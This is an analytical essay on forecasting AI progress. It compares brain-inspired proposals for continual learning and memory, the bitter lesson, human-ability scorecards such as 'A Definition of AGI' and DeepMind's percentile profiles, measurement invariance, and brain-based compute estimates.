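Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the brain as having two parts, a learning algorithm and a mostly hardwired system that sets goals, priorities and rewards. A baby doesn't have to learn to dislike bitter tastes, for example, but does have to learn which foods are bitter. Without innate drives, a brain-like learner would have no reason to learn one thing over another. Language models can pick up human-like goals from text because people with such drives wrote it.

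### The linear algebra test

Byrnes also argues that notes can never fully replace changes to the weights. Notes can keep track of information, but he thinks that understanding a new field means building concepts on top of one another, as a student does over months. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) sets out the argument, and in the discussion below it he proposes a thought experiment:

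1. Developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data.
2. They train the model and then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window.
3. They ask it questions that go beyond the textbooks.

Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. To understand that, a reader must first understand how a matrix multiplies a vector, and before that what a matrix is. A language model has a fixed number of layers to work through these steps before it produces a token, and it starts the next token at the first layer with the same weights. A student's brain changes during learning, so difficult concepts become familiar over time.

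One commenter replied that a model can write down what it has worked out. The written words go back in at the first layer, so a chain of reasoning can be much longer than the number of layers. Reinforcement learning could also teach the model to write explanations suited to the way it reads. Byrnes answered that a model that can't understand the textbook won't understand these notes either, because they are just more textbook. The commenter agreed that the models of March 2026 would fail the test, but thought later ones might pass.

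Nobody had run the experiment at the time. It would be worth running because a clear success would refute Byrnes's claim. A failure would be less informative, since the next model might still succeed.

Most jobs don't require a new field of knowledge. Byrnes makes a similar point when he explains how language models complete programming tasks that take people eight hours. He imagines a person who has read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night. This person could do the tasks by combining familiar ideas, without learning anything new. If he is right, a model could do much programming work despite the limitation he describes.

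### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

In 2026 language models produced several new results in mathematics, including a disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about points exactly one unit apart. Byrnes did not change his view. In the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), he pointed out that mathematicians could understand such results quickly with concepts they already had, whereas a teenager would need years to learn advanced number theory.

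He also thinks that reinforcement learning mostly makes models choose familiar steps more reliably. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the rate to 95%, the chance of success is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Byrnes does not count this as discovering a new kind of solution, because the model could already take every step. But a forecaster should count it as a new ability, because the model now solves a problem it would never have solved before.

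Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to turn the limitation he attributes to language models into concrete predictions about what they will and won't do. This makes his view difficult to use for forecasting, even if it is correct.

### Would brain-like AI arrive suddenly?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that the new kind of AI will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years". He expects it to need so little computing power that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train it to human level. He thinks that once it does anything impressive, researchers would need at most about 30 person-years of work, over at most about two years, to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.

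A commenter on the post argues that progress would be more gradual. The first brain-like systems would probably be inefficient, and companies would run them on large clusters and combine them with language models long before anyone could train one on a gaming graphics card. The commenter also questions Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, and estimates that going from a skilled human level at Go to far above the best player took 30 to 300 times more computation. An algorithm suited to neurons might also run poorly on computer chips, another reason to expect weak early versions.

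### The predictive-coding proposal

Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, agree with Herd that episodic memory is missing, but want to build it into a model together with action and hierarchy. They start from predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and learns from its mistakes. A shopper who thinks an avocado is ripe expects it to feel soft. If it feels hard, the prediction error immediately changes the shopper's belief about that avocado, and many such errors slowly improve their knowledge of what ripe avocados look like.

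Language models learn by prediction too, but from text they can write "this avocado is soft" without ever having predicted what happens when someone presses one. The proposed design has two linked networks, which in simplified form are:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

aₜ = π(sₜ)

The network f predicts the next state of the world, sₜ₊₁, from the current state and an action chosen by π. Because the action is an input, f can learn what pressing an avocado does.

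These networks form a hierarchy. A high-level action such as "drive to the shop" sets up lower-level versions of f and π for steering and braking. They run until the driver arrives or something goes wrong, and then control returns to the higher level. Episodic memory, at the top, keeps track of goals and recent events. The system would save events it had predicted badly and train on new combinations of them during an offline "sleep" phase.

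The case for joining the parts is that each would supply what another needs. For example, how surprising an action's result was would determine what the memory stores, so no script would be needed to choose. But Rao and colleagues also describe a version that connects an existing language model to a separate world model, memory and policy networks, which is much closer to Herd's approach.

Small versions of the action and hierarchy components have learned to navigate mazes and to break objects into parts, but this is little evidence about a system as large as a modern language model. Some of the argument relies on the failures of models from 2025 and earlier at puzzles and planning, and later models may not fail in the same way. The proposal is also too loose to test easily. For example, Rao and colleagues say that GPT-5's method of sending different questions to different models is consistent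 with their recommendations, although it has little to do with predicting the results of actions.

### Sutton and learning from experience

Rich Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, thinks an intelligent system should learn from its own actions throughout its life. A language model instead learns to predict what a person would write next. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that a model trained this way has no goal in the outside world, and so can't find out from experience whether it did the right thing.

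Sutton's proposed design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop. A cooking robot with this design might learn as follows:

1. It notices that a gently simmering pot often matters for reward.
2. It sets itself the problem of getting a pot to simmer.
3. It learns an option for doing so, which ends when the pot simmers.
4. It learns what usually results from the option and how long it takes.
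5. It uses "get the pot to simmer" as a single step in longer plans.

The robot would keep building new options from old ones for as long as it worked. Rao and colleagues note that this resembles their own hierarchy. But OaK needs networks that can keep learning for years without forgetting or losing the ability to learn, a problem that is still unsolved.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's best-known objection to designs like Herd's comes from his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into AI systems. This usually helps at first, but progress then slows, and general methods that can use more computing power overtake these systems. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly through massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go, speech recognition and computer vision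 later followed a similar pattern. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

On this view, a script that tells an agent when to stop and think is another piece of built-in human knowledge that training should eventually replace. Sutton applies the same objection to language models because they depend on human writing, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models. Byrnes predicts brain-like AI, though he hopes nobody builds it before it can be made safe. The objection applies less to this kind of AI because it would share the brain's way of learning rather than the knowledge people have built up with it.

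The lesson is that general methods eventually overtake hand-built designs, but it gives a forecaster no dates. Hand-built designs can lead for years first, and a forecast for the next two years may fall entirely within that period. The lesson also cannot mean that design never matters, since people designed the transformer.

### Learning to use a memory

Herd's proposal and the bitter lesson are easier to reconcile if a faculty consists of a place to store information and the skill of using it. Developers can provide a text store, and the model can learn the skill through general training. Rao and colleagues cite an early example, Neural Turing Machines, a 2014 design in which a network learned to read from and write to an external memory.

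Developers could train a language model agent in a similar way:

1. The agent does one task and writes notes.
2. A fresh copy of the agent does a related task with only those notes.
3. The software adds the scores from both tasks and uses the total as the reward.

Suppose the agent attempts the first task twice and succeeds both times, scoring 1 each time. In one attempt it notes that the website rejects postcodes with a space, and the copy then succeeds, bringing the total to 2. In the other its notes are vague and the copy fails, so the total stays at 1. Training therefore makes useful notes more likely without anyone having to write a rule about what to record.

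Models differ in how well they use the same kind of note. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) describes a test in which models were given an irrelevant note about apples. Claude ignored it, but Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning it. This is only one person's experience, but it illustrates how the same memory store can help one model and distract another. The post also says that newer models use memory more successfully, and predicts that notes and longer contexts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without a breakthrough.

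### What each view implies about progress

| View | What should come first | How fast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add faculties to a language model | Step-by-step reasoning, then memory and self-checking | Gradual at first, then faster as the parts help one another | Better control and memory together add no more than they do separately |
| Find the brain's learning algorithm | Little sign of progress until researchers understand it | Sudden, within about two years of the first impressive results | A model with fixed weights masters and extends a field missing from its training |
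| Join action, hierarchy and memory | Models that learn the results of their own actions | No clear prediction | Models without separate action networks become equally good at planning and physical tasks |
| Learn only from experience | Networks that can learn for years without breaking down | Depends on solving that problem | Systems based on human text stay ahead even after continual learning becomes reliable |
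| Train a model to use its memory | Skills that software can score quickly, then skills that pay off later | Grows with training | Agents trained to take notes gain nothing from them on unfamiliar work |

Language model developers also disagree about how quickly missing faculties can be added. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that continual learning is a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that it may be easier than it seems. Some investors are funding alternatives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes work on world models, pure reinforcement learning and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

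### How developers built the systems of 2025 and 2026

The main coding agents contain many of the parts Herd listed in 2023. *My research agenda and work* describes how their software keeps lists of plans and subgoals and periodically reminds the model of its current goal. The agents also write notes and search old records. But Herd was mostly wrong about how developers would get these parts to work. Since reinforcement learning improved their reasoning, the models themselves make many of the decisions that Herd expected scripts to make.

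Control improved before memory partly because developers can reward good reasoning sooner. Software can check the answer to a mathematics problem in seconds, but a note that a model saves may prove useful only ten tasks later, which makes feedback on memory slower and more expensive.

Learned reasoning has replaced AutoGPT's fixed steps, as one would expect from the bitter lesson. But developers have kept separate text stores, and training still begins with human writing. The leading coding agents do not automatically update their weights from each user's work, so lifelong learners of the kind Sutton describes have not replaced them. These agents also lack the separate world-model and action networks that Rao and colleagues recommend.

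In 2025 Byrnes predicted that language models would remain research aids, like programming editors, and not become autonomous researchers. The prediction now looks less likely to be right, because by December 2026 language models wrote most of the leading laboratories' code and did a growing share of their research. Byrnes had also used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as an example of how a simple solution might stay hidden for a long time. A proof was found with AI in November 2026.

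His claim about new concepts is still open, because success with existing concepts doesn't test it. The lack of a brain-like rival is also weak evidence against him, since he puts its arrival between 2030 and 2050 and expects little warning. A forecaster can therefore give his view some weight when estimating the chance of a sudden change, but has little reason to use it to rule out language models doing particular jobs.

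## Scoring AI against lists of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by 33 researchers, scores AI systems on a list of human abilities. A score of 100% means that an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, so the meaning of its total depends on how far one ability can make up for another, and on whether tests that psychologists designed for people measure the same abilities in a machine.

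### How correlations become a list of abilities

The scorecard comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the model of human intelligence that most major intelligence tests now follow. The theory grew out of the British psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

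Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce these correlations. It treats each test score as:

score = loading × factor + everything else

A test's loading on a factor is how strongly the test depends on that factor. On a standard scale, the correlation between two tests that share a single factor equals the product of their loadings on it.

Suppose several hundred people take two verbal tests (vocabulary and general knowledge) and two spatial tests (rotating shapes and folding paper in the mind). Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.7, and tests of different kinds at 0.4. A simple analysis would go like this:

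1. The verbal tests correlate more strongly with each other than with the spatial ones, so the analyst assumes a verbal factor. If both tests depend on it equally, each has a loading of about 0.84, because 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.7. The spatial tests get their own factor in the same way.
2. The two factors must themselves be correlated, or verbal and spatial tests would not correlate at 0.4. If r is the correlation between the factors, 0.84 × r × 0.84 = 0.4, so r is about 0.57.
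3. A general factor, known as g, accounts for that correlation. If both factors depend on it equally, each has a loading of about 0.76 on it.

CHC theory has the same three levels. Raymond Cattell divided general ability into fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they have learned. His student John Horn added further abilities, and in 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 400 sets of test data. Kevin McGrew later merged their models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes McGrew's version as having g at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom.

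Psychologists still disagree about what g is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the well-established correlations between scores on different mental tests from the claim that a single capacity in the brain causes them. Without such a capacity, the correlations could arise because every test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them. They could also arise because abilities help each other grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

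The broad abilities in CHC theory also come from differences among people who mostly have all of them to some degree, whereas studies of patients like H.M. involve people who have lost an ability that others have. Factor analysis would miss an ability that everyone had equally, because a score that never varies can't correlate with anything.

### The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues gave ten abilities 10 points each.

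| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
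| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which note is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

McGrew co-wrote the paper, but its list modifies his. It leaves out smell, touch and movement, treats speed as one ability instead of several, and separates long-term storage and retrieval, which his list combines.

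The detailed scores matter more than the totals. GPT-5's working memory looks weak because eight of the ten points available are for sounds, images or combinations of the two. Both models got the full two points for text, but that test was too easy to separate them. They can't both have had flawless working memory for text, since Wang and Sun found that 2025 models often gave outdated values when a list kept changing.

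GPT-5 earned none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations. It also failed to earn the point for adapting to a hidden rule, which Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. On speed, both models scored for reading, writing and arithmetic but got nothing on the other seven tests, which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer.

Hendrycks and colleagues base these scores on task descriptions and examples rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can then test a model by hand and award the points. They accept that two graders may reach different totals, but a developer can't raise the score just by training on one published dataset, and graders can switch to better tests as they appear. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that nobody can quietly drop the abilities on which a favourite model does badly, because psychologists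 fixed the definition's broad structure in advance. But it notes that the definition leaves open whether an AI may rely on a person to prompt it.

Performance above the human standard earns no extra points. A model that proves new theorems gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that has mastered school calculus, so the total can stay the same while AI becomes far more useful in some fields. Hendrycks and colleagues intend this, because they are measuring human-level breadth, and they state that the score does not directly predict automation. They also define 100% as mastery of every tested area, which a college degree does not guarantee.

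These results are from 2025. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November, used the published scores. Some of the lost points would probably be easier to earn now. Google's Gemini 4 models guess far less than earlier models did, and in tests by Haznitrama and colleagues, the best models sorted text cards as well as people. Without a new assessment, though, the 57% score of a model more than a year old is weak evidence about the best systems of December 2026.

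### Adding the scores or multiplying them

The total is an ordinary average, in which ten points gained anywhere count the same. A geometric mean multiplies the scores instead:

average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

As fractions of full marks, GPT-5's scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their product is zero because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage.

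| GPT-5's scores | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 57% | 0% |
| With full marks for speed | 64% | 0% |
| With 1 point out of 10 for memory storage | 58% | 49% |
| With full marks for memory storage | 67% | 61% |

A perfect memory would add ten points to GPT-5's average score and perfect speed would add seven, so the two improvements look similar. But the geometric mean stays at zero until the model can store memories, however fast it is, and the first point for memory raises it more than the other nine together.

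Choosing between an average and a geometric mean involves a claim about whether weak abilities act as bottlenecks. Averaging treats abilities as substitutes, so great knowledge can compensate for a poor memory. A geometric mean treats each ability as multiplying the value of the others. Herd made a similar assumption when he argued that better control makes memory more useful. A perfect system scores 100% with either method, so the choice affects only how far away such a system seems to be, which is what forecasters want to know.

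Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the average hides failures. He covers the range of possible views with one formula:

score(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the generalized mean of the scores is their ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. As p falls further, the lowest scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest one matters. Fourati averages the results for p between −1 and 1. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. These figures use an earlier version of the ability scores, in which GPT-5 had 58%.

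These figures depend on how Fourati handles the zero. He replaces it with one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With the final scores, using one in a thousand would give 31%, and one in a trillion would give 4%. No memory test could distinguish between these three replacements for zero. Fourati also notes that his 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support for his figure because the designers of a puzzle set decide how hard it is.

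How the list divides abilities affects the score as much as the formula does. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept storage and retrieval together, as in McGrew's list, GPT-5 would have scored 2 out of 10 for the combined ability. Its average over the resulting nine abilities would be 61%, and its geometric mean would be 54% instead of zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they concede that other weights could be reasonable. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and they warn that an AI that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the full cognitive profile along with the total score.

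A profile also lets a forecaster weight abilities differently for each job. Someone who checks invoices needs accurate reading and a memory for past mistakes, but doesn't need musical judgement. Under a geometric mean of all ten abilities, a poor sense of rhythm would count as a bottleneck even for that job.

### DeepMind's percentile profiles

The framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 gives no total score. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but recommend measuring it separately.

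They propose three stages:

1. Researchers test the AI on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate one ability where possible, vary in difficulty and format, and remain private so that they can't end up in training data. An independent group should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to the same tools. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone in it has completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree.
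3. For each faculty, researchers calculate the percentage of people whom the AI outperforms.

An AI that did better on the memory tasks than 620 out of 1,000 people would be at the 62nd percentile for memory. This is clearer than a score of 4 out of 10, which nobody has linked to how people actually perform. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking solid human comparisons.

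Private tasks address an old worry about programs built for a single test. After IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that a program built for one quiz had not shown intelligence. He proposed giving computers a new set of IQ tests written by experts. In the harder version, programmers could not add data or algorithms after learning what the tests were.

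According to Burnell and colleagues, an AI that scores below the human median on any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real tasks. One that scores above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

The middle standard is stricter than it sounds, because few people meet it. If scores on every faculty followed a bell curve and each pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about 1 person in 11 would score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 in 1,024 would. Most employed adults are therefore below the median on at least one faculty, so an AI could fall short of this standard and still be as well rounded as the people it works with.

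The framework has not yet produced a result forecasters can use. The paper illustrates its method with three hypothetical systems, and no full profile of a real system appears to have followed by December 2026. The Kaggle contest was meant to supply some of the missing tests. Burnell and colleagues also wrote that researchers still had to find out how each faculty relates to performance at real work, and that companies should test an AI directly on the job they want it to do.

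### Do abilities go together in models as they do in people?

A list of human abilities summarises people well because those who score high on one test of an ability tend to score high on other tests of it. Researchers have tested whether the same is true of AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

| Source | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained by one general dimension | Narrower groups found |
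|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | Not estimated | Comprehension, language modelling and reasoning |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Knowledge and reading combined |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | None clear |
| People, as Ilić and Gignac summarise | | | 40–50% | About 16 broad abilities |

Burnell led the first of these analyses before DeepMind's framework. The three groups he and his colleagues found only partly resemble human ones. Comprehension and reasoning resemble CHC abilities, but language modelling, which means predicting the next token accurately, has no obvious counterpart in an intelligence test. Models trained to follow instructions also tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. The analysis covered only 29 models, and the three-factor solution fitted the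 data rather poorly.

Ilić and Gignac used far more models and tested CHC theory more directly. They sorted 12 benchmarks into four human abilities: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. If the theory applied to models, the scores should have fallen into these four groups, but the analysis did not produce a usable result with them. They found a very strong general factor and one group that combined knowledge with reading.

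The human ability a benchmark is said to test can be a poor guide to which other benchmarks a model will do well on. Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short scene, as a test of fluid reasoning. Across the models, its scores correlated at 0.95 with those on a benchmark they had classed as reading, but only at 0.45 with those on another of their reasoning tests, made up of mathematics questions.

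They suggest that the general factor is strong partly because models' scores are more reliable than people's. Models don't get tired, and many of the tests had hundreds of questions, which reduces random error. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.73 to 0.63, still above the human level. All 12 tests also used text, which could raise the correlations, but even verbal tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

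Krakauer adds that models' scores on different abilities can correlate for a reason that has little to do with the structure of a mind. A sample of people is roughly a snapshot of one population, whereas models come in a sequence, each built to improve on the last and trained on much of the same text. Early models do badly at everything and later ones do well. In the same way, if researchers tested children aged 5 to 15 together, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary, because both increase with age.

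Models may also have begun to specialise. When Krakauer divided them by date, one general dimension explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason in writing appeared. However, the later group had only four models. With so few, a single dimension must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random, and usually explains much more.

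Larger samples, including the 156 models that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed, still favour a strong general factor. But these analyses covered mainly language, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, so they don't show that all abilities improve together or that missing ones will soon catch up. They could not have detected a separate ability to store memories, since a score that is zero for every model can't correlate with anything. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score in *A Definition of AGI* rose by 30 points while memory storage stayed at zero.

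### When the same score means different things

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving a model an intelligence test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both this paper and *A Definition of AGI*.

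Their main requirement is measurement invariance, which means that a test works in the same way for two groups. They write a person's score on item i as:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the ability that the test should measure, λᵢ is the loading, αᵢ is the score expected when ξ is zero, and εᵢ is chance and everything else. Invariance requires that people and models with the same ability have the same chance of each score:

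F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

Suppose ξ is verbal ability in standard deviations from the average, and people's scores on a vocabulary test follow 50 + 10ξ. A person who scores 70 is two standard deviations above average. Models are trained on text that includes dictionaries, so their scores might follow 70 + 2ξ. A model that scores 70 would then have average verbal ability. If the two formulas differed only in the constant, the test could still rank models against each other, but it could not compare a model with a person.

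Self-rating questionnaires are a clear example of how scoring AI on human measures can fail. *GYROval (2026)* reports results from 29 of them. Many contain pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with the first usually disagree with the second, and their average answers to the two kinds of statement were negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82). Models tended to agree or disagree with both, which made the correlations positive (0.61 to 0.81). This kind of bias explained 81–90% of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's.

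An ability test has right answers, so a habit of agreeing can't distort it in the same way. But there is still reason for doubt, because HellaSwag's odd correlations suggest that some loadings differ, and Hou and colleagues found that psychologists' groupings of tests did not reliably help predict a model's scores.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) concludes that researchers can't compare scores between people and models directly until they show invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in both. It adds that a poor fit may mean the test needs redesigning, not that the model lacks the ability. With open models, researchers can also disable parts of the network to see which ones an answer depends on.

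Invariance would be hard to demonstrate even in principle, because a researcher has to estimate the loadings from a sample of models, and there is no natural population to sample from. If Krakauer is right that the correlations changed once reasoning models arrived, loadings from 2024 might already be wrong for 2026 models.

If a model can recall yesterday's conversation, it can do that task, whatever the test measures in people. But when a forecaster uses the score to predict performance on other tasks, the test needs to measure the same ability in models as in people, a property called measurement invariance. Psychologists can predict something about a person's job performance from a reasoning test because they have checked such predictions against how people performed at work. Nobody has done this on a similar scale for models.

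Hendrycks and colleagues make the stronger kind of claim, since they want to find out whether an AI has the underlying abilities that people have. They address worries about memorised questions by rewording them or using similar new ones, and by treating success on any dataset as necessary but not sufficient. These checks would expose a model that had memorised the answers, but they would not establish that an item has the same loading in models as in people.

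This is less of a problem for DeepMind's framework because it measures what a system can do, not how it does it. Even so, Burnell and colleagues warn that scores can be wrong because tasks fail to isolate the intended faculty, are badly designed, or produce results that vary randomly between attempts. A percentile for "memory" would predict little if the memory tasks mainly tested reading.

### Which tools count as part of the system

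By 2025, agents could already save notes and search them later, but GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these aids as "capability contortions", ways of using a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and don't scale to weeks of work, and that retrieving documents can't replace an integrated memory. They have in mind something closer to a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights to include new experience.

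*a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why written reasoning is allowed if notes are not. A model that reasons in writing is also using its strength in producing text to make up for a weakness in logic. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that sometimes reasons before answering, so some of its points probably came from written reasoning. The post also uses an example from the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a pack of wolf-like aliens thinks as one person, although each member alone is no smarter than a wolf. Testing the members separately would not detect that person.

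The objection is right that no sharp line separates a model from its aids. Efficiency is a matter of degree, and written reasoning also takes a lot of computation. But this doesn't show that notes work as well as human memory. That has to be tested, as Continual Learning Bench does.

The decision greatly affects the totals. If a saved transcript earned GPT-5 only the three points for verbatim recall, its average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%.

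Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind take the other side. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and because customers use the parts together. They admit that this creates problems. If an AI looks up historical events online, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

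The software around a model can also change its score without giving it any obvious new ability. OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that result used special software for OpenAI's model, and the score was 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. A forecaster estimating what an employer could do with the model should use results from the setup the employer can buy, but comparing two models or measuring progress over time requires results from the same setup each time.

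## Estimating compute and data needs from the brain

Some forecasters use neuroscience only to estimate how much computation a brain does, then ask when developers could afford that much to train an AI. By a common estimate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years. xAI used about 500 times as many to train Grok 4 in 2025. Models are also trained on at least 50,000 times as many words as a person hears while growing up.

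### Four ways to measure a brain

The usual unit of compute is the floating point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. A computer's speed is its number of operations per second, or FLOP/s.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate a computing speed that would be enough to do the brain's tasks. The minimum may be far lower. He compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying the only bridge in town. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

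The mechanistic method, which he trusts most, adds up the signals between brain cells:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses.
2. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
3. A simple model of one signal's effect takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated.
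4. The total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This estimate leaves out slower chemical signals and cells other than neurons, which Carlsmith doubts would add much. Scaling up one very detailed model of a single neuron would instead give about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

The functional method takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up the compute required to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations per second would be enough to match the retina's detection of edges and motion. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons or something else, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and estimates based on neural networks that predict its signals more closely range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain.

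The limit method uses physics. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts at 310 kelvin, so it can erase at most:

20 / (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If imitating the brain takes at most one FLOP per erased bit, this is also an upper limit in FLOP/s. The fourth method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, is based on how much information the brain's parts exchange.

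Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. One Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. What the data centre can do also depends on its software, so this estimate does not imply that it can do the work of 700,000 people.

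### A lifetime of computation

Developers create that software by training a model, so forecasters care more about the total computation in a training run than about speed. The human equivalent is everything a brain computes while its owner learns. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates for five models.

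| Model | Release | Training computation (FLOP) | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 350 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 210 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

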